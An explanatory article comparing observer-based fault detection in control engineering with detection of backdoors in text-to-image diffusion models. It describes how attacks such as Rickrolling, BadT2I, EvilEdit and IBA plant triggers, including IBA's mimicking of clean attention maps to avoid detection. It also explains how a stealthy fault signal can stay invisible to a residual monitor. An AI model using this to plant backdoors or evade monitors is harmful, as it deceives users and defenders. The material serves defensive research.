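# Detecting backdoors by perturbing inputs: the comparison with observer-based fault detection, and how adversarial triggers defeat it

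## Diffusion models, backdoors and the detection problem

Fault detection is the branch of control engineering concerned with detecting faults in a machine while it runs. A common method is to run a mathematical model of the machine alongside it, give both the same input and monitor the difference between their outputs, called the residual. Some faults have no visible effect in normal operation, so engineers sometimes inject a small known signal to reveal them. Security researchers now use a similar method to look for backdoors in AI models that generate images. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Several detectors perturb the input, or some quantity inside the model, and check whether the model responds as it does to clean inputs.

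Unlike wear in a bearing, a backdoor is designed by someone who can read the papers on detection and plan around them. It is therefore unclear whether a monitor that perturbs a system and checks its response can catch a fault designed to respond normally. Control engineers and backdoor researchers treat their methods separately, and comparing them is an interpretation, not a finding of either field.

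### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard version, which starts from the opposite process. Take a training image $x_0$ and add a little Gaussian noise, again and again, for $T$ steps, with a small fixed number $\beta_t$ setting the amount at step $t$. Sums of Gaussian noise are themselves Gaussian, so a single equation jumps straight to any step:

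$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

Here $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the equation multiplies the image by about 0.28 and the noise by about 0.96 at step 500. By step 1,000, the factor on the image is about 0.006, so the result is almost entirely noise.

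Each training step draws an image, a step $t$ and some noise $\epsilon$ at random, combines them using the equation above, and adjusts a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ to bring its estimate of the noise closer to $\epsilon$. The loss is the average squared error, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$.

To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards, from $t = T$ to $t = 1$:

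$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\big(x_t - \gamma_t\,\hat\epsilon_t\big) + \sigma_t z, \qquad \gamma_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the noise that the network predicts from $x_t$ at step $t$. The bracket subtracts a small part of it, the factor in front restores the scale, and $\sigma_t z$ adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last. Each step changes the image only slightly, so generating one image takes many steps and produces a series of noise predictions, which some detectors use.

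Running the diffusion process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced it by compressing the image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and running the diffusion process on that. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used for most of the attacks and detectors discussed below, follows this design. It consists of a text encoder, an autoencoder that converts between images and latents, and a denoising network called a U-Net.

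The prompt enters through the text encoder, which turns it into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of a word). Layers inside the U-Net then mix those vectors into the image features by an operation called cross-attention. Write $H$ for the image features, one row per position in the latent, and $E$ for the token vectors. Three learned matrices produce queries, keys and values:

$$Q = HW_Q, \qquad K = EW_K, \qquad V = EW_V$$

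$$R = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Every image position has a query, and every token has a key and a value. The score for how well a position matches a token is the dot product of the position's query and the token's key, divided by $\sqrt d$ to keep the numbers in range, where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. Softmax exponentiates a position's scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. If a prompt had only two tokens, "red" and "boat", with scores of 0 and 2 at some position, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88, and the layer would pass on 0.12 of the value vector for "red" plus 0.88 of the one for "boat". *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise describes the output as a combination of text values weighted by the match between image and text. The weights of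 one token across all positions form its attention map, a rough picture of where in the image that word acts.

The sampler then exaggerates the effect of the text. As Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, explain, the network makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines them:

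$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(\text{prompt}) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big)$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is above 1, the result overshoots the prompted prediction. This amplifies whatever the text pathway carries, including the effect of a trigger.

### What a backdoor is and how it gets in

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) class backdoors as a special case of data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a model's training data before or during training. They distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to attack an already trained model. The term "backdoor" has since widened to include backdoors that attackers plant without using any data.

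*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes two goals for the attacker, high utility and high specificity. High utility means that without the trigger the model performs at least as well as a clean one on the usual measures. High specificity means that with the trigger it accurately produces the result the attacker chose. In the paper's scenario, a user downloads the model, measures its image quality on clean data and keeps it if the results are good. A backdoor that meets the utility goal passes this check by design, so the check provides almost no evidence of whether a backdoor is present.

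Users run strangers' models because training their own takes so much computing. Rombach and colleagues reported that training the most powerful pixel-based diffusion models of their day would take 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor. Most people download a finished model from a public site such as Hugging Face and use it as it is, or fine-tune it a little.

An attacker can compromise a model before publishing it by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, meaning images and captions that tie the trigger to the target. The attacker can also leave the denoising network unchanged and alter the text encoder so that it gives triggered prompts a different meaning. A third method is to edit the weights directly, without training.

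Backdoors in image classifiers typically force one wrong label, but an attacker has more options with an image generator. The attacker can make the model produce one fixed picture whenever the trigger appears. Zhai and colleagues built backdoors that stamp a patch of pixels on the image, replace one kind of object with another (a cat where the prompt asked for a dog), or impose a style. They also point out that a model's owner can legitimately plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark.

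A backdoor in a diffusion model is harder to detect when its outputs vary. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, note that the target may be a whole class of images, or an abstract concept such as erotic content, and the pictures can then differ from one run to the next. A different cat each time is much less conspicuous than a fixed target image, which would appear repeatedly.

### The five test attacks

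In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors against five attacks that differ in their location in the model and in what triggers them.

Rickrolling, the attack of Struppek and colleagues, alters only the text encoder. Its trigger can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic "o" that looks the same as the Latin one. When triggered, the model either follows a hidden prompt instead of the user's or adds an attribute, such as a style, to the requested image.

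VillanDiffusion covers models with and without text prompts, so the trigger can be in the caption or in the starting noise. In text-to-image models, the attack changes the denoising network but not the text encoder.

BadT2I, from Zhai and colleagues, fine-tunes the denoising network on poisoned image-text pairs. When the prompt contains the trigger text, the model adds a patch to the image, swaps one object for another or changes the style.

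*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the matrices that produce keys and values in cross-attention. The edit takes about a second, needs no data and changes 2.2% of the model's parameters. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful cat", and "beautiful" and "cat" keep their usual meanings when used separately.

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA), whose trigger is a rare sentence structure. Many sensible prompts can fit that structure, so there is no odd word to find. The attacker plants the backdoor in the text encoder and also trains the encoder so that triggered prompts produce attention maps resembling those of clean prompts.

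The five attacks are not equally reliable. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, VillanDiffusion produced its target 99.5% of the time, IBA 97.5%, Rickrolling 97.25%, EvilEdit 75.75% and BadT2I 65.5%. The EvilEdit paper reports up to 100%, so the set-up evidently matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues also measured each model's Fréchet Inception Distance, which is how far generated images depart statistically from real ones, with lower scores being better. Unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 19.08, and four of the backdoored models scored between 18.34 and 20.82. Rickrolling scored 72.05, so in that test it missed the utility goal that the other four met, and a simple quality check should be enough to reveal the difference.

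### Two detection tasks and three levels of access

Input-level detection checks, while the model runs, whether an input carries a trigger. Guan and colleagues compare it to a firewall because the detector sits in front of a working service, rejects suspicious prompts and lets the rest through. Model-level detection checks whether the model itself contains a backdoor, without needing a triggered input.

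The model-level task is harder in one way, because the trigger might be any character, phrase or grammatical pattern. Li and colleagues name this large space of possible triggers as a main obstacle for model-level methods. An input-level detector doesn't have to search that space, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger. But it reveals much less about the model, since it can correctly pass a million clean prompts without showing whether the model is safe. Most detectors that perturb something and measure the response work at the input level.

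A defender's access to the model determines what they can perturb and measure. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, defines three levels of access for attackers, which also apply to defenders. With black-box access, a person can only submit inputs and see the finished images. Grey-box access adds intermediate outputs, such as the U-Net's output at every step, but not the weights. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and all intermediate computations.

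*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible case of grey-box access. A company that sells an image service will not show its weights to an outside auditor, but it agrees by contract to provide the noise predictions its model makes during generation and a small set of clean prompts for comparison. The auditor can then look for irregularities in the denoising process.

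These limits determine which test input a defender can use, where a test input is a known perturbation applied to make a backdoor visible. A black-box defender can only reword the prompt or shift the starting noise, and must judge the response from the images. A white-box defender can perturb the model's internals, for instance by scaling the attention scores, and measure what changes there. An auditor who receives only logs may be unable to apply a test input at all.

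### How researchers score a detector

A detector usually gives each input a suspicion score and rejects inputs that score above a chosen threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one.

Suppose three clean prompts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three triggered prompts score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Pairing each triggered prompt with each clean prompt gives nine pairs. The triggered prompt scores higher in every pair except 0.3 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. A detector that assigned scores at random would get about 50%.

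A value well below 50% is worse than random but more informative, because it means the detector reliably scores triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. In Li and colleagues' comparison, one detector reached 99.9% against Rickrolling and 5.5% against IBA. Reversing its scores would raise the 5.5% to 94.5% but lower the 99.9% to 0.1%, so a defender who does not know which attack to expect cannot tell whether to reverse them.

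AUROC also doesn't account for how rare triggers are. Li and colleagues put triggers into half of their 1,000 test prompts for most attacks, but a public service would presumably see them in a much smaller share. If a detector caught 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, and one prompt in 10,000 carried a trigger, only about one alarm in 530 would be real.

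## How an observer produces a fault signal

Control engineers have always had to weigh false alarms against missed faults when automating fault detection. Their simplest method is limit checking, which sounds an alarm when a sensor reading leaves its normal range. Nyberg and Frisk (2020), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, add that the limits can depend on operating conditions, so an aircraft's monitor can use different limits at different altitudes and speeds. Engineers can also compare two sensors that measure the same quantity, or three if they need to know which one is wrong. But duplicate hardware costs money and takes up space. Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, describes how a mathematical model can replace the duplicate sensor.

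### The model and the observer

The plant is the physical system that engineers want to monitor, such as a motor or a power grid. Its state $x$ is a list of numbers, for instance a speed and a current, containing everything about the plant's past that affects its future. A linear model advances the state one time step at a time:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Ed_k + Ff_k$$

$$y_k = Cx_k + Gf_k$$

Here $u$ is the known input, $y$ is the measured output, $d$ is any unknown but harmless influence, and $f$ is the fault. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the healthy plant, while $E$, $F$ and $G$ determine where $d$ and $f$ enter. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model but splits $d$ into disturbances and noise. Disturbances are few and have large effects, so the monitor should cancel them. Noise can enter in many places but has limited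 effects, so the monitor only needs to keep its influence small.

An actuator fault, such as a valve that opens too far, acts like an extra input, so $F = B$ and $G = 0$. A sensor fault does not act on the plant and enters through $G$. Chen notes that $f$ can be chosen to represent very different failures. If a sensor sticks at zero, for example, $f$ is minus the true reading. If a component wears and the matrix $A$ changes by $\Delta A$, the fault term is $\Delta A\,x$. This fault is multiplicative because its effect scales with the state. An additive fault, such as a constant sensor bias, does not depend on the known input.

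*From Structural Analysis to Observer-Based Residual Generation for Fault Detection* (Pröll, Lunze and Jarmolowitz, 2018) defines fault detection as a test of whether the measured inputs and outputs are consistent with the fault-free model. In principle, an engineer could rearrange the model's equations until only measured quantities remained, then check whether the equations held. In continuous time, though, the rearranged equations usually contain derivatives that no sensor measures. An observer avoids the need for these derivatives by estimating the state.

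The crudest version is a simulator that starts from a guess $\hat x$ and applies $A$ and $B$ to it at every step. If the plant is unstable, any error in the guess grows without limit. The Luenberger observer, named after the engineer David Luenberger, adds a correction based on the measured output:

$$\hat x_{k+1} = A\hat x_k + Bu_k + L(y_k - C\hat x_k)$$

The bracketed term is the residual, $r_k = y_k - C\hat x_k$. The engineer chooses the gain $L$, which determines how strongly each residual corrects the estimate.

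To find what drives the residual, define the estimation error $e = x - \hat x$ and subtract the observer's equation from the plant's:

$$e_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Ed_k + Ff_k - A\hat x_k - Bu_k - L(Ce_k + Gf_k)$$

The two $Bu_k$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$e_{k+1} = (A - LC)e_k + Ed_k + (F - LG)f_k, \qquad r_k = Ce_k + Gf_k$$

The known input cancels out, so an operator can speed up, slow down or reverse the motor without changing the residual of a healthy plant with an exact model. Only disturbances and faults can drive the residual. The initial error dies away if every eigenvalue of $A - LC$ has magnitude below 1, and a suitable $L$ exists whenever the outputs reveal every part of the state that would not die away on its own.

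The input cancels only if the observer's $A$ and $B$ match the plant's. If the plant instead has $A + \Delta A$, the error equation gains a term $\Delta A\,x_k$. The state $x_k$ depends on the input, so the input affects the residual again.

### A worked example

Take a plant with a single state, $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + u_k$, whose sensor reads the state directly, so $y = x$. With a gain of $L = 0.5$, the error shrinks by a factor of $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ at each step. Suppose that the observer's estimate is exact when a fault begins at sample 0, and that there is no noise. The residual then behaves as follows:

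| Fault | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator adds 1 to the input | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| Sensor reads 1 too high | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

At every step, the actuator fault adds 1 to the error and the observer removes 60% of the error. The error climbs until these amounts are equal, at $1/0.6 = 1.67$. The alarm condition lasts as long as the fault does.

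The sensor bias behaves differently because the observer uses the faulty sensor to correct its estimate. At sample 0 the full bias appears in the residual. The correction then pulls the estimate towards the biased reading, and within a few steps the estimate is about 0.83 too high. Only 0.17 of the bias remains in the residual, although the sensor's bias has not changed.

Chen found a more extreme case in a simulation of an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its pivot. The same fault signal, applied to each of three sensors in turn, produced a lasting residual for two of them. For the third, the residual returned to zero after a short transient while the fault continued. Chen therefore distinguishes a detectable fault, which affects the residual at some point, from a strongly detectable one, which still affects it after the transient has died out. No choice of gain in that type of observer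 made the third sensor's fault strongly detectable. The one-state example would behave the same way if its coefficient were 1 instead of 0.9.

### Setting the threshold

Real residuals are never exactly zero, so the monitor needs a threshold. If engineers know the largest possible disturbance, they can calculate the largest residual that a healthy plant can produce. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) gives this maximum as the disturbance bound multiplied by the system's worst-case amplification from disturbance to residual. In the example, a disturbance contributes its full size at first, then 0.4 of it, then 0.16 and so on, which adds up to a factor of 1.67. If the process noise never exceeds 0.12 in either direction, the threshold is $0.12 \times 1.67 = 0.2$, because a healthy plant's residual can't exceed that value.

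With this threshold, the actuator fault keeps the alarm on. The sensor bias produces residuals of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.22, then 0.19, so without noise the alarm sounds for four samples and stops. An operator could easily dismiss it as a glitch. Noise would sometimes push the residual back over the threshold. If every noise value between −0.12 and 0.12 were equally likely, the alarm would sound on about 36% of samples after the residual settled.

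Changing the gain does not fix this. A lower gain leaves more of the bias in the settled residual, but it amplifies the noise in the same proportion, so the threshold has to rise too. No stable gain brings the settled residual above the no-false-alarm threshold. A constant disturbance of 0.1, within the allowed 0.12, would make a healthy plant settle one unit higher. A settled sensor bias of 1 produces exactly the same readings, so nothing computed from the inputs and outputs can distinguish the two.

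A bias that grows slowly is even harder to detect. If it rose by 0.02 per sample and stopped at 1, the noise-free residual would never reach 0.2. Engineers call slowly developing faults incipient, and Chen describes detecting them as perhaps the hardest challenge for a monitor in a safety-critical system.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. At 0.15, with the same uniform noise, the alarm would go off on about 57% of samples with the settled bias and about 2% of samples from a healthy plant. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* examined this trade-off on 1,000 randomly generated systems, each simulated for 100 seconds without faults. In many of them, a threshold at 75% of the guaranteed level did not significantly increase the false alarm rate. The worst case requires the disturbances to occur in the most damaging order, which seldom happens by chance.

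Some noise, such as Gaussian noise, has no upper limit, so any finite threshold will sometimes produce a false alarm. In that case, engineers set the threshold as a multiple of the residual's standard deviation. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) gives the usual figures: two standard deviations produce false alarms on 4.6% of samples and three on 0.3%. It calls the remaining 95.4% and 99.7% detection probabilities, which is misleading because they are the chance that a healthy residual stays within the threshold. The chance of catching a fault depends on the fault's size. Even a 0.3% false alarm rate can be too high, since a monitor taking 100 independent samples a second would raise a false alarm about every four seconds.

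Using several samples together makes a small fault easier to detect. Suppose a fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation. A single sample crosses a three-standard-deviation threshold only about 2% of the time. The average of 25 independent samples has one-fifth of the spread, so the same shift is now five standard deviations, and the average crosses its own three-standard-deviation threshold about 98% of the time. However, this delays detection by 25 samples. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) develops thresholds for detection with and without the residual's history, without assuming that the noise has a fixed limit.

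Averages like this work best with a Kalman filter, an observer whose gain minimises the expected estimation error for noise with known statistics. When the plant has no fault and the model is right, the filter's residuals have zero mean, a known spread and no correlation from one sample to the next. An engineer can therefore test each property separately, and a fault that leaves the mean at zero may still change the spread.

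Model error requires an adaptive threshold, which rises and falls with the input. Suppose the example plant's real coefficient is 0.88 but the observer still uses 0.9. With a constant input of 1, the plant settles at 8.33 and the residual at −0.28, which is outside the threshold of 0.2 even though nothing has failed. With half that input, the residual settles at −0.14 and raises no alarm. If engineers know that the coefficient could be wrong by 0.02, they can raise the threshold to 0.48 when the input is 1. Chen derives the general version by passing the input through a filter scaled to the largest expected model error. While the input is large, faults whose effects stay below the raised threshold go unnoticed.

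If wear has lowered the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.88, the change is a multiplicative fault, and the same calculation applies. When the plant is at rest with no input, the residual is zero, so engineers may need to apply a test input to reveal the fault.

### Cancelling a disturbance

Raising the threshold tolerates disturbances at the expense of missing small faults. An unknown-input observer instead cancels a disturbance from the residual completely, however large it is. The engineer needs to know where the disturbance enters the plant, which is the matrix $E$, but not its size or timing. Chen's version adds a direct contribution from the measurement to the estimate:

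$$z_{k+1} = Nz_k + TBu_k + Ky_k, \qquad \hat x_k = z_k + Hy_k$$

Set $T = I - HC$. For a plant without sensor faults, the estimation error is then $e = Tx - z$, and the disturbance reaches it only through the product $TE$. The design therefore starts by choosing $H$ so that $TE = 0$, or equivalently $HCE = E$. The engineer then sets $N = TA - K_1C$ and $K = K_1 + NH$, where the remaining gain $K_1$ makes $N$ stable. All the other terms cancel, leaving

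$$e_{k+1} = Ne_k + TFf_k$$

This works under two conditions. First, the matrix $CE$ must have the same rank as $E$, which means that every independent disturbance must have its own distinct effect on the sensors. An engineer therefore cannot cancel more independent disturbances than there are independent measurements. Second, what remains after the cancellation must allow a stable observer.

Another drawback is that the matrix $T$, which removes the disturbance in the last equation, also multiplies the fault. If an actuator fault enters the plant in the same direction as the disturbance, $TF$ is also zero and the fault does not appear in the residual. The one-state plant is the extreme case. Its only sensor gives $H = 1$ and $T = 0$, so after the initial transient the residual is zero whatever the plant does, and the observer cannot be used to detect plant faults.

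Sheikhi and colleagues express the same limit in terms of healthy behaviour, the set of all input and output records that a fault-free plant could produce under some initial state and some disturbance. A fault is detectable if every record it produces lies outside this set. If a healthy plant could produce the same record, no residual generator can detect the fault without also raising a false alarm on the healthy plant. Widening the range of disturbances that the monitor must ignore enlarges the set, so more faults produce records inside it.

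Chen demonstrated unknown-input observers on a simulated chemical reactor with a heat exchanger, using three measurements. A linear model cannot capture the strongly nonlinear effect of temperature on the reaction rate, so Chen treated the whole nonlinear term as an unknown disturbance. One observer responded to faults in the concentration and temperature of the incoming chemicals, and the other to faults in the coolant. The simulation ran for ten hours, and a fault began after four. The residuals stayed almost at zero before the fault, then rose clearly in the appropriate observer, even when the coolant fault was only 2% of the input. The scheme still worked when Chen changed coefficients in the plant by 0.5% to 50% without redesigning the observers.

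The reactor is a favourable case because the position of the nonlinear term in the equations is known. Chen notes that in most practical systems engineers have to estimate $E$. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a compromise for plants where exact cancellation is impossible. Engineers record data from a healthy plant, calculate how much the model's errors contribute to the residual, and choose the filter that minimises this contribution while keeping a set minimum sensitivity to the fault. These two aims conflict, and engineers still have to choose a threshold, since a lower one catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms.

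### Parity equations

Engineers can also build a residual without estimating the state. In the one-state example, three consecutive pieces of data from a healthy plant must satisfy $y_k = 0.9y_{k-1} + u_{k-1}$. If each record is a point in three-dimensional space, all the healthy points lie on a plane. The parity equation

$$p_k = y_k - 0.9y_{k-1} - u_{k-1}$$

is zero on that plane and nonzero off it.

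For a larger plant, the engineer stacks the outputs from a window of $s + 1$ samples into one vector $Y$ and the inputs into another vector $U$. Without faults or disturbances, the model gives

$$Y = Wx_{k-s} + MU, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^s \end{bmatrix}$$

where $M$ collects the effects of the inputs. The state at the start of the window is unknown, so the engineer looks for a matrix $V$ with $VW = 0$ and computes $V(Y - MU)$. The unknown state drops out. In the example, $W$ has the entries 1 and 0.9, and $V = [-0.9,\ 1]$ gives the equation above. A long enough window always allows such a $V$, because the outputs eventually contain more numbers than the unknown state.

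Chen shows that parity equations are equivalent to an observer whose gain removes the entire initial error in a finite number of steps. For the one-state plant that gain is 0.9, which makes $A - LC$ zero. The residual from the earlier observer is a smoothed version of the parity residual: $r_k = 0.4r_{k-1} + p_k$. A sensor bias of 1 gives a parity residual of 1 at the first step and 0.1 at every later step, while the threshold for noise of up to 0.12 is now 0.12. The settled residual is again below the threshold, as it must be, because neither calculation adds any information about the plant. Sheikhi and colleagues recommend designing with parity equations, which are simpler, and then running the result as an observer, which is easy to update as each sample arrives.

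### Finding the faulty component

One residual can show that something is wrong, but identifying the failed component usually takes several. To find a failed sensor, engineers often use a bank of observers, each of which leaves out a different sensor. If sensor 2 fails in a plant with three sensors, the two observers that use it produce large residuals and the one that leaves it out does not. This pattern identifies the failed sensor if only one fails at a time.

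Chen contrasts this arrangement with a bank in which each residual responds to only one fault. Such a bank can identify several faults at once, but it is hard to design and tends to leave no freedom for making the residuals insensitive to disturbances or model error.

Actuator faults are harder to isolate because the actuators' effects mix in the state before any sensor measures them. The engineer can build an unknown-input observer for each actuator, which treats that actuator's input as unknown and cancels its effect. This requires the same conditions as cancelling a disturbance. If two actuators affect the state in the same direction, the engineer cannot use any bank of observers to tell which one has failed.

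### From Beard to learned observers

In 1971, Richard Beard at MIT introduced the idea of replacing duplicate hardware with a model. He designed a single observer whose gain makes each fault push the residual in its own fixed direction, so the direction identifies the fault. Harold Jones refined the method in 1973, and engineers now call it the Beard–Jones fault detection filter. Also in 1971, Mehra and Peschon proposed statistical tests on a Kalman filter's residuals, and in 1975 Clark, Fosth and Walton used Luenberger observers to detect faults. Model-based diagnosis has since become routine in some industries. According to Nyberg and Frisk, diagnosis can account for more than half of the software in a car's engine management system.

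All these methods need equations for the plant, but good equations may not exist for complicated nonlinear systems. Several recent designs therefore learn part of the observer from data. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical transformation that turns a nonlinear system into a larger linear one, for which an observer is easy to build. Neural networks learn the transformation and its inverse from data with fault-free sensors. The detection threshold combines bounds on the noise with the largest network error on a fault-free test set. Errors outside that test set could be larger, so the threshold's reliability depends on how representative the test data are.

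Identifying the faulty sensor is harder with a neural network, because a fault in one sensor passes through the network and can raise the residuals of healthy ones. Cao and colleagues therefore look at how much each residual jumps between consecutive samples. An abrupt fault produces a spike in the sensor where it occurs, though a gradual fault produces little or none.

*A Deep Learning Diagnostic Observer for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Alsamadi, Pacheco and Honeine, 2026) keeps the observer's algebra but learns its parity vector, which plays the role of $V$ above. Training adjusts the vector to bring the residual close to zero on data without anomalies. The learned observer has about 263,000 parameters and was tested on 248 time series from medicine, weather, industry and other fields. It averaged 0.776 on a variant of AUROC that tolerates small errors in timing. The next best method,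 CrossAD, scored 0.750, and the two versions of MOMENT, a general-purpose model with 53 million parameters, scored 0.684 and 0.670.

Those datasets contain outputs but no inputs, so the method reconstructs the input from the output. It therefore loses some of the strength that an ordinary observer gets from receiving the plant's input independently. If the reconstruction attributes part of an anomaly to an unusual input, that part will cancel from the residual, as the effect of any other input does.

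*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) keeps a Luenberger-like observer and adds neural networks that estimate the actuator and sensor faults. The last layer of each network continues to adapt in order to keep the fault estimates in directions that the engineer can tell apart. The observer still uses a model of the healthy plant, and the networks learn only the departures from it.

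### What the method takes for granted

An observer compares the plant with a model, so the model has to describe a healthy plant. Engineers can independently check the equations of a model derived from physics. For a model learned from data, Sheikhi and colleagues list two requirements: the training data must contain no faults, and the inputs must vary enough to bring out all of the plant's behaviour. If a fault were present during the recording, the model would learn it as part of the nominal response, and the residual would stay near zero while the fault continued.

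Setting the thresholds also requires either a bound on the size of the disturbances or their statistical distribution. A bound that is too small will set off false alarms in healthy plants, and one that is too large will hide faults. In the one-state example, a noise bound of 0.12 was enough to hide a settled sensor bias of 1, and doubling the bound would hide a bias of just under 2.4.

Finally, the method assumes that faults are not designed to avoid detection. Most designs place no restrictions on the fault signal, but this does not protect them against sabotage, because the possible signals include ones that keep the readings within the healthy set. An attacker who knows the model can calculate such a signal, and the residual cannot reveal it. Sheikhi and colleagues include deliberate, stealthy manipulation in their definition of a fault, but leave the contest between a monitor and an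 attacker outside the scope of their survey.

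## What a test input can reveal

Some faults show only under certain inputs to the plant. Heirung and Mesbah (2019), in *Input design for active fault diagnosis*, give the example of a car travelling at constant speed on a straight road. Nothing in its behaviour shows whether the brakes work until the driver taps the pedal. The paper therefore distinguishes normal operation, in which people run a system assuming it has no fault, from fault-free operation, in which it has none.

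### A fault that scales with the input

Take the one-state plant from the previous section, $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + u_k$, with an observer gain of 0.5, noise of up to 0.12 in either direction and a threshold of 0.2. Suppose that wear reduces the actuator's gain from 1 to 0.8. The plant now follows $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + 0.8u_k + w_k$, where $w_k$ is the noise, but the observer still uses a gain of 1. The estimation error, which equals the residual because the sensor reads the state directly, becomes

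$$e_{k+1} = 0.4e_k - 0.2u_k + w_k$$

With a constant input and no noise, the residual settles at $-0.2u/0.6 = -u/3$. Noise can move it by up to 0.2 either way. The values in the last column below hold if all noise values within the bound are equally likely.

| Constant input | Settled residual | Range with noise | Samples with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 | about 10% |
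| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 to 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 to −0.1 | about 90% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 to −0.3 | 100% |

At zero input the worn actuator has no effect, so the monitor could run for years without an alarm. An input of 0.3 leaves the settled residual inside the threshold, and only noise that pushes in the right direction reveals the fault. To guarantee detection under the worst possible noise, $|u|/3$ must exceed 0.4, so $|u|$ must exceed 1.2.

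A larger input would not help with the sensor bias from the previous section, because that bias is additive. Sheikhi and colleagues note that in a linear system with a perfect model, the input does not affect how well a monitor can estimate an additive fault.

Feedback control can also hide the worn actuator. Suppose a controller adjusts the input to hold the state at 3. A healthy plant needs an input of 0.3 for this, and the worn plant needs 0.375. The output stays at 3 in both, so a limit check on the sensor finds nothing. The worn plant's input is a quarter higher, but a healthy plant with a constant disturbance of −0.075, well within the allowed 0.12, would need the same input and produce the same residual of −0.125. Heirung and Mesbah note that controllers exist partly to compensate for variations like these, so a fault can go unnoticed for a long time while it gets worse.

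### Inputs that separate the models

Heirung and Mesbah define active fault diagnosis as designing a test signal, injecting it into the system and using the resulting data to diagnose faults. The calculation that turns the data into a diagnosis can be the same as in passive monitoring, but the engineer chooses the input.

One approach is to choose an input for which a healthy plant and a faulty one cannot produce the same output. The engineer lists several models, one healthy and the others faulty, and sets bounds on the noise and the starting state. Let $\tilde u$ be a sequence of $N$ inputs, and let $\Psi_i(\tilde u)$ be the set of all output records that model $i$ could then produce. If none of these sets overlap, the measured record can fit only one model. Raimondo, Marseglia and colleagues (2016), in *Closed-loop input design for guaranteed fault diagnosis using set-valued observers*,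 find the shortest test that can achieve this, then look for the cheapest input of that length:

$$\min_{\tilde u} \sum_k u_k^\top R\,u_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Psi_i(\tilde u) \cap \Psi_j(\tilde u) = \varnothing \ \text{ for all } i \neq j$$

Each $u_k$ must also stay within its permitted range, and the matrix $R$ determines how much each input costs.

In a linear plant, the input moves each output set without changing its size or shape. Two sets are therefore disjoint exactly when

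$$N_{ij}\,\tilde u \notin Z_{ij}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the difference between the two models' responses to the input, and $Z_{ij}$ contains every difference that noise and the starting state could explain. For one step of the example plant, starting from a measured state, the worn actuator changes the output by $-0.2u$. Noise can account for a difference of up to 0.12 in each model, or 0.24 in total. The sets separate when $0.2|u| > 0.24$, which again gives $|u| > 1.2$.

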